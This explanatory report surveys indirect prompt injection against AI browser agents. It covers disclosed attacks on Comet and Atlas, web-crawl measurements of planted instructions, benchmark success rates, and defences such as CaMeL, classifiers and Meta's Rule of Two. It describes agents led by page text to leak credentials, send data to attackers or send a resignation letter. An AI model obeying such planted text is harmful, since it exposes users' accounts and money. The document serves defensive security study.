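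An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++* that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. To buy the stroller, the agent has to follow the shop's instruction to choose a colour first. The model must judge from context which instructions belong to the parent's errand, and an attacker can write text that makes it judge wrongly.

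Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its own powers a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy described the classic example in 1988, in which a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output in the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Similarly, the parent's agent can order things from the parent's account, although the stranger who wrote the review can't.

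Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whose permission applies to each request. This is much harder with a language model, which can't reliably identify whose request it is acting on. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

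### From chatbots to logged-in browsers

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first it mostly referred to people typing instructions into a chatbot to override its developer's. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an indirect version in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that attackers can leave instructions in material the chatbot will later retrieve, without needing access to the chatbot itself.

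A chatbot that only writes answers can mislead its user, but a browser agent can also act. It may have access to the parent's email, shopping accounts and saved payment details at the same time. The model has the same weakness as in 2023, but an attacker can now use it to read messages or spend money.

Browsers have long kept websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. If the parent has a bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site's code can't read the bank's page or its cookies. But the rule restricts websites' code, and an agent works for the user, so it can read one tab and type into another, much as a person can. Users often want this, for example to copy a delivery address from an email into an order form. But if a malicious page can direct the agent, the agent can carry private data to that page without any site's code breaking the rule.

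In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI features in January and February. They demonstrated cross-site data theft in ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents enough access for such an attack if an injection succeeded. In these products, the same-origin policy protects data only as well as the agent resists injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, but their agents could do less.

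The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic had not replied by April. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. That seems to miss the point, since the study mainly examined how much an injection could reach once it worked.

### Disclosed cases

The best-documented case began on July 25, 2025, when researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser to the company. Comet's assistant passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which the user only asked for a summary of a discussion page. A comment on the page directed the assistant to the user's email, and the attacker obtained enough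 information to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Perplexity put a first fix in place within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A later fix appeared to work on August 13, and Brave published its findings a week after that. Brave then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack.

In October, Brave found another weakness, in Comet's feature for asking about screenshots. In a follow-up post that Willison quotes, Brave called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Willison added that the post didn't make clear whether the vendors had fixed the latest bugs. Perplexity allegedly dismissed separate reports about malicious links as having "no security impact", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

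OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*. These measures didn't prevent Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, or one that the security firm LayerX disclosed in June 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Atlas and Comet among the products affected by LayerX's attack, which presented its request to the agents as part of a game. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and that most vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of June.

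Other findings are harder to attribute to a product. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft in several agentic browsers but did not name them because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. In *AI agent security* (2026), Constantin reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, and Constantin traces all four attacks to the same underlying flaw.

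These were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from customers. They show what an attacker could do with a particular version of a product, but not how often people attempt such attacks.

### How common is such text on the live web?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Checking the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Adding two indexes of internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387.

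Injections like the one in the stranger's review were rare in the Common Crawl sample. Site operators had put 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar posts. Most of the injections were invisible to human readers.

The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent purpose. The counts add up to more than the total because some injections had several purposes.

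| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

How much of this is harmful depends on whose interests count. Less than 0.1% of the total were attempts to steal data, and about another 1% were attempts to make the AI system run damaging commands. The promotional text, about 10%, could cost a shopper money. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it targets crawlers and scrapers, and the site owners responsible may regard it as self-defence.

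Many site owners seem to be using injections to express refusals that belong in robots.txt or preference signals. An operator can respect such a refusal without letting its agent take orders from web pages. The operator can treat "do not train on this content" as a statement of what the site's owner wants, and decide in advance how its systems will respond to requests of that type.

In April 2026, Google reported that its own search of Common Crawl had found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, text meant to deter AI agents, and a small number of malicious injections, most of which looked like experiments. Malicious injections grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the page counts behind that figure. The security company Forcepoint also saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it found the same templates on several domains and took this as a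 sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

These searches probably undercount injections. They look for known phrases, so they miss unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl contains little from social media or pages behind a login. A malicious site could also show its injection only to agents and send Common Crawl a clean page.

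Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious. Three AI models then judged whether each page really contained an injection, and 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. That percentage applies only to the flagged pages, not to the web or to everything the agent read. Still, the count is about five times the number of pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, which suggests that searches for fixed phrases miss many injections.

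Most injections already on the web don't work very well. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked the models to summarise each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. The rate was highest when the software had stripped the page to plain text, as simple fetchers do, because this removes signs that the text was hidden from people. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

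### Starting to obey and finishing the job

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent would carry out an attacker's plan, which a summary test can't measure. It uses working copies of a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, where the attacker can post only what an ordinary user could. The agent has a harmless task, such as commenting on a post, while the attacker uses posted text to try to make it do things like delete a project or change an account's email address.

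Agents began to follow the attacker's text in 16% to 86% of tests, depending on the model, but they achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 began to follow the text in 85.7% of tests and achieved the goal in 16.7%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 50% and 3.6%.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability. An agent might start a malicious task and fail to finish it, just as it might with a legitimate one. This is poor protection, because an agent that gets better at completing legitimate tasks also gets better at completing malicious ones. Agents have become far more capable since early 2025, so their safety now depends much more on whether they start a malicious task at all.

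The leading models have become better at resisting orders planted in web pages. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step web tasks, and none of the 140 succeeded. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, but Saban notes that these figures tend to come from retired models and from the weakest model in each test. The improvement seems specific to browsing, since some hand-written attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against the same models working as coding agents.

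Hand-written attacks are an easy test, however, because the attacker doesn't get to learn from failure. Attackers can do so in large red-teaming competitions, where people try to break a system so that its developers can find the weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an early competition and calls for urgent attention to the problem before companies deploy agents more widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it.

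Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest covered coding agents, agents that call software tools, and agents that operate a screen. Attacks on screen-operating agents, the group closest to browser agents, succeeded 3.13% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

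Chen and colleagues used software to test injections from their collection on an agent and rewrite each one after every failure. Some of the original injections worked on only a few percent of tasks. After rewriting, they succeeded in 79% of cases on average and in up to 95% for some agents.

| Test | Attacker's text | Complete attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | Written in advance | 0% to 17% of tests |
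| Saban | Written in advance | 0 of 140 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Revised by people after each try | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Revised by software after each failure | 79% of cases on average |

The results in the last two rows are closer than they look, because the competition counted every failed try against the attacker, whereas Chen and colleagues counted a case as a success if any try worked. If each try had a 3% chance and the tries were independent, an attacker who made 30 would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Attackers may also be able to reuse a successful text. The 44 attacks in the competition's benchmark that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

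A shopper who uses a leading model today is therefore probably safe from most of the injections already on the web. The risk is much greater from an attacker who can practise on the same product in private and publish only the injection that works. Even a low success rate matters to an operator whose agents read millions of pages.

Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, and a test can wrongly attribute these to an attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) checks for this in shopping tasks by running the same agents with and without an injection. Every combination of agent and model failed more often under attack, by 16 to 27 percentage points on one of the paper's two measures. The injections therefore caused most of the failures it records.

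### Pages that mislead without giving orders

A page can also steer an agent without telling it to do anything. The stroller's seller might post invented reviews or falsely claim that only one is left. Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from information could be misled this way, because it has to rely on the page for information. An instruction to agents can also be harmless. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context when summarising their pages.

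Evtimov and colleagues review experiments from 2024 showing that agents can be misled in ways that people wouldn't be. In one, changes to a product photo that no person would notice made agents favour that product. In another, agents were distracted from their tasks by pop-ups that people would know to ignore. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats deceptive pages as a separate threat and compares them to social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that, to some extent, these are "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines".

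*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* measures how often persuasion techniques divert agents from realistic tasks. The techniques succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and small changes to the interface or context could double the rate. But the benchmark's pages combine persuasion with instructions, as LayerX's game did, so its results don't isolate the effect of persuasion.

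Nobody knows how common purely misleading pages are. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections tried to override the agent's task directly, but they had searched for the phrases people use to do that. A fake review with no instruction in it wouldn't appear in their data.

It is also hard to say where deception begins. Shops have long arranged their pages to sell, and a "bestseller" label aimed at agents isn't obviously worse than one aimed at people. An agent can compare prices across shops, but it has few ways to check whether a reviewer ever owned the stroller. A fake review would probably harm the parent less than a hijacked account, but the parent would also be less likely to notice it, because the agent was supposed to recommend a stroller.

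## How well do the defences against such pages work?

An operator can train its model to ignore instructions in a stranger's review, and it can limit what the agent can do if the model follows them anyway. Most products now do both. Training has made the leading models much harder to mislead, but they can still be misled. Fixed limits in the software can rule out some kinds of harm, though they usually make the agent less useful.

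### Training models to give page text less authority

The simplest measures change how the software presents a page to the model. The software can repeat the parent's request after the page's text, or use spotlighting, which marks that text to make its origin more obvious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these methods are easy to add to an existing agent but depend on what the model has learned, so they do not guarantee protection.

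Operators also train models on attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a browser it has since retired. OpenAI trained a second language model to attack the browser agent and learn from its successes and failures. This model could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before committing to it. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked.

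The approach seems to be working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that the model resisted in automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. In another test, a browsing agent had access to a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

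Training causes the user little inconvenience, because it doesn't interrupt the task. But pages also contain instructions that the agent needs to follow, so OpenAI has to train the agent on legitimate tasks at the same time.

### Screening pages with a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that checks pages for injections. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that Chrome's agent runs one on every page it processes. The classifier works in parallel with the main model, which limits the delay, and stops the agent from acting on content it classifies as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the agent. Other systems use a model to delete suspicious instructions and pass the rest of the page to the agent.

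David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly. A trained classifier should cope better with new wording, but false alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand, it would raise roughly 125 false alarms for every real injection. Their search missed many injections, so the true ratio is probably lower, but an operator still has to decide how many tasks it will interrupt to stop one attack.

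Anthropic has tested its browser-use safeguards together, rather than a classifier alone. Its attacking software adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.8% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 10.8% with the older safeguards and 1.9% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. Because the older safeguards barely helped, knowing that a product has a screening system is little help in judging how safe it is.

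### Asking the user before risky actions

Chrome's agent asks for permission before it opens some sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before a purchase, a message or another consequential action. The browser identifies sensitive sites by comparing the address with a list, so nothing on a page can make the model skip the check. Recognising a consequential action can depend on a model's judgement, which is less reliable. Atlas had a related feature, "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

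OpenAI tested how its models behaved when given a policy on when to ask for approval. The models worked as agents in realistic office software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8%, 8.0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0%, 7.4% | 6.8%, 4.3% |
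| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1%, 8.8% | 4.3%, 4.5% |

This test measured only how well the policy prevents an agent's own mistakes, not how well it stops injections. The policy made a large difference to purchases by the older model. It made no real difference to data leaks by Astra, perhaps because an agent asks only when it notices that a step is risky, and sharing a file can look routine.

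Confirmations also use up the user's attention. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of someone who approves a warning without reading it. A parent who has to approve every click will probably do the same. A single request at checkout that shows the product, price and address is worth reading, but the parent still can't tell from it if a planted review made the agent reject a better stroller an hour earlier.

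### Limiting sites, logins and actions

The simplest limit is to keep the agent logged out, which OpenAI recommends whenever the task allows it. The parent's agent can compare strollers while logged out and needs the account only to buy one. OpenAI also advises giving the agent a specific task, because a broad instruction to do whatever is needed makes it easier for an injection to steer the agent.

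Meta's post turns this into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

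The stroller errand has all three properties, since the agent reads strangers' reviews, uses the parent's account and places an order. Meta's solution for a similar example, a travel assistant, is to have a person confirm every reservation or payment and to let the assistant open only web addresses from trusted sources. The second restriction matters because an agent that composes its own addresses can be tricked into including private data in one, which sends the data to whoever runs that site.

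The parent could also have the agent compare strollers in a logged-out session and buy one in a fresh session. The fresh session would not include any injection the agent read during the comparison. But the agent still has to open the product page to buy the stroller, and the reviews are on that page, so the parent would still need to approve the order.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". This label is too generous, because an agent with no private data can still post spam on an attacker's behalf, and an agent that can't act can still give its user a false answer. Meta is more careful in its text, acknowledging that an agent that satisfies the rule can still pass on misinformation or make mistakes, and that a design that follows the rule can fail.

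David C cites a stricter idea from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's information should drop to that person's level of privilege. If this rule were applied literally, an agent that had read a stranger's review could do only what the stranger could do. That would protect the parent's account very well, but it would also prevent the agent from buying the stroller.

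For each task, Chrome is designed to keep one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate function, which has no access to page content, decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add. The agent can pass data only to sites on the second list, and the model doesn't receive advertisements from unrelated sites. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

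These lists address the problem Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied, in which an agent carries data between sites that the browser would otherwise keep apart. If the stroller errand involves only one shop, a misled agent shouldn't be able to open the parent's email. But Chrome's first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Lists of sites also can't separate the stranger's review from the shopping cart, because both are on the shop's site.

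### Fixing the plan before reading the page

A more radical design never lets the model that chooses the actions read the page. Willison proposed the basic pattern, which uses two language models. One can use the agent's tools but sees only trusted instructions, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL.

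Suppose the parent asks for the cheapest well-reviewed stroller under $200 from a particular shop. CaMeL's planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools. It then writes a program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
pages = search_shop("stroller")
options = reader(pages, "name, price, rating")
choice = cheapest(options, max_price=200, min_rating=4)
order(choice, address=saved_address)
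```

The software runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the shop's pages and stores them without showing them to the planning model. The reading model then extracts the names, prices and ratings, and the software labels these values as coming from the shop's pages. Ordinary code picks the cheapest suitable stroller. Before placing the order, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules. These might require that the delivery address come from the parent's account and that the parent approve any purchase based on text from a page.

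If a review tells agents to email the parent's order history to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending email and the reading model has no tools. If a review supplies a new delivery address, the rule about addresses blocks it. But a review might still cause the reading model to report five stars for a bad stroller, and the program would then choose that stroller. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

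In tests on simulated tasks for teams of agents, using five underlying models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with a version adapted for teams. CaMeL's rules about where data may go were switched off, so the reduction came from fixing the plan alone. The adapted version completed fewer legitimate tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

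CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In one demonstration, a database contained an injected instruction. One agent retrieved the data, and a coordinating agent included a summary of it in a request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. An adapted version of CaMeL avoids this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately.

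CaMeL can't do tasks whose steps are on the page. If the parent says "return the stroller and do whatever the shop's returns page asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading that page. Browser agents constantly face this problem because they often don't know which buttons a shop has until the page loads. The program can include a branch for choosing a colour, but it can't anticipate every pop-up. CaMeL should therefore work better with shops that offer agents ready-made functions for searching and ordering than with shops where agents have to click around. Letting the planning model read the page whenever it got stuck would solve this, but would also expose it to injected instructions.

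*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that contains stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

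Chrome uses part of this idea. Its main model reads pages and decides on each step, but a separate model called the User Alignment Critic has to approve every action. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the main model proposed opening the parent's email while shopping for a stroller, the critic should refuse. The main model would then revise its plan, and could hand control back to the parent if the critic kept rejecting its proposals.

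This makes Chrome's agent much more flexible than CaMeL, because it can change its plan with each page. But the critic is also a language model, and it judges each action with limited context. It has a good chance of noticing if the agent opens email, but is much less likely to notice the wrong stroller going into the cart, since that looks like what the parent asked for.

### Attack rates reported in 2026

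AI companies now publish much more about prompt injections than they did a year ago, but they don't all report it in the same form. VentureBeat compared their releases in June and found that Anthropic gave separate results for browsing, coding, computer use and other tools, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. Google had published no injection score for its Gemini 3 models. Parker writes that Chrome's engineers use attack success rates to check each change, but gives no figures.

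The table lists some of the year's results. The Opus 4.6 results come from an earlier report by VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs red-teaming contests and builds benchmarks from them.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
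| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The company released two more models in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

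These numbers are a poor basis for ranking products because the tests differ. Some count each attack separately, while others count a scenario as a failure if any of several attempts works. The strength of the attacks and the software around the model also vary. Performance depends heavily on the kind of task as well. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, but did very badly when it operated a screen.

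The two Gray Swan results are the closest to a fair comparison, and they favour Opus 5. Both companies also improved on their earlier models, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gray Swan's test of Astra covered coding and other tools as well as computer use, so a parent choosing a shopping agent can't judge the risk directly from that result. Opus 5's failure rate was zero across 129 scenarios, but the true rate in similar ones could still be as high as 2.8%.

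Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Repeated attacks aren't independent, so the success rate for one attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate for many. In Gray Swan results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while almost no attacks worked in others, so further attempts on the hard ones added little.

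By the same arithmetic, the number of attempts explains only part of the gap between OpenAI's two figures for Astra. If each attack had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with Gray Swan's 8.5%. Gray Swan used a curated set of attacks from its contests, which may have been stronger than those OpenAI's software produced.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

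A defence can do well against old attacks and fail once an attacker has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules).

Defenders have responded mainly by attacking their own systems in the same way. OpenAI's attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. Google generates malicious test sites, concentrating on attacks that could do lasting harm or reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts. It also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of Chrome's agent security. Anthropic now reports results against adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browsing, and runs a live bug bounty.

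Testing defences with a company's own attacking software is much better than using a fixed list of old attacks. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative. But the software can find only the weaknesses it is good at finding, and outside attackers may think of something else.

David C notes that attackers will probably need to refine their attacks, and that developers can look for the failed actions they leave behind. An attacker who practises on a commercial agent usually has to send each attempt through the operator's model, so the operator may be able to spot the practice before the finished injection reaches a real shopper. Watching for this requires detailed records of what agents read and do, which reduces the privacy of everyone else who uses the agents.

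### Whether anyone can fully solve the problem

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and he advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

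OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expects to keep reducing the risk. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risk "a feature not a bug".

Seven months later, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, a headline in The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers. The evidence better supports the more cautious title of Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The result shows that successful attacks have become rare in that test, but not that the model has gained the boundary between instructions and data that David C says it lacks. His argument shows that failures remain possible, but not how often they will happen.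 They could become rare enough for a shopper to reasonably ignore, though not for a bank with millions of customers.

CaMeL comes closest to a guarantee, because the software enforces the plan whatever the reading model does. But it guarantees only that page text won't add steps to the plan or cause data to be sent where the rules forbid it. An invented review that praises a flimsy stroller does neither, so CaMeL wouldn't block it.

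## Would signed pages or provenance records make web content trustworthy?

Even with a design like CaMeL, the agent has to decide what to believe. Proof of where web content came from might help, depending on what the parent's agent needs to know. It might need to know which site sent the page, who wrote the text, whether anyone has altered it, or whether it is true and safe to act on.

Four schemes give some of this information. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock, is already nearly universal. Signed HTTP exchanges would let one company's server deliver another company's page with proof of its origin. HTTP message signatures let a server sign parts of its response. C2PA Content Credentials are provenance records, which are attached to content as signed data describing who or what made it and how it was changed.

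| Scheme | Which site sent it? | Who wrote it? | Has anyone altered it? | Is it true and safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Yes, the domain | No | Covers the journey only | No |
| Signed HTTP exchange | The domain that signed it, whoever delivers it | No | Covers changes since signing | No |
| HTTP message signature | The holder of the key | No | Covers the parts the server signed | No |
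| C2PA Content Credentials | No, because the record travels with the file | The tool that signed, and the publisher if it adds its identity | Covers most changes since signing | No |

The last column is the same in every row because software can check a signature but can't calculate whether a stroller really folds with one hand.

### Signing what the server sends

Once a TLS connection closes, an agent can't prove to anyone else what a shop sent it. If the shop offers a stroller for $150 and then charges $190, the agent's saved copy of the page isn't proof of the offer, because the agent could have edited it.

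An HTTP message signature would settle that dispute. Web Bot Auth uses this format to sign agents' requests, and a server can sign its responses the same way. The shop might sign the date, the address the agent requested and a digest of the page, which would cover the price. Browsers don't normally check such signatures, so shops have had little reason to add them.

*Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2020), written at Google, proposes that a site sign a page together with its address. The browser then treats the page as the site's own even if it arrives from another server. Google's search engine could therefore deliver a stored news article quickly while the address bar showed the newspaper's domain.

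Browser makers disagreed about the design. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found it "thorough and well-considered" but objected that it changed the web's basic security architecture and created new kinds of attack for site owners to consider. Mozilla also worried about giving more power to the large companies that would deliver other people's pages. Chrome's announcement, *Intent to Ship*, acknowledged that Mozilla had rated the feature "harmful" and that no other browser engine had committed to it. Google replied that it had addressed a confidentiality concern, and that another proposal already moving through the IETF raised the same concern about bypassing the site's own server. Google went ahead with the feature in Chrome, but Yasskin's draft expired in January 2021.

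Signed exchanges would suit operators that keep copies of pages, because an operator could prove which site a stored page, such as a stroller comparison, came from. The copy could still be out of date, because the draft specification allows a signature to last up to seven days and a price can change several times in a week.

### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, designed its provenance records mainly for photos and video. *Content Credentials*, its technical specification, describes how a camera or program creates a record. The camera or program writes statements, called assertions, such as which device took the photo or that someone cropped it. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. It then lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim.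 If someone later changes the photo, the hash no longer matches it.

Software that checks provenance records also looks at who signed them. C2PA keeps a list of authorities that may issue certificates to approved products. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a record "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if its signer's certificate also traces back to that list. Anyone can produce a valid record, so an agent that checked only for validity would learn only that the record was intact.

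The signer is normally a tool, not a person. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the core standard covers the machine, application or service that made the record. A publisher adds its own name in an extra signed statement, which requires a second certificate. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers that software can use to check those names.

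Under C2PA's principles, the specification should not judge whether a record is "good" or "bad". Critics complain that the specification's promoters are less careful about this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the specification's only security claims are that checkers can detect both tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The second claim does not cover any part of the file that the signer has excluded from the hash.

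### Records for text and web pages

C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3, published in December 2025. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can carry the provenance record, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers don't display. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment. Plain text can carry it as a string of invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting.

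Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that storing the record in invisible characters breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, though they expect that it won't usually interfere with searching or displaying text. Some defences that protect agents against prompt injection remove invisible characters, which would remove the record too. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text* notes that the specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

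Web pages avoid that problem but change constantly. writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a software library for signing pages, computes the hash from the exact bytes of the page, so the check fails if a delivery network removes even spare spaces. A shop that shows each visitor different stock levels or delivery dates would have to sign each version after its last change. A simple fetcher would also have to check the provenance record before converting the page to text, because the conversion discards the record.

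### Adoption and lost records

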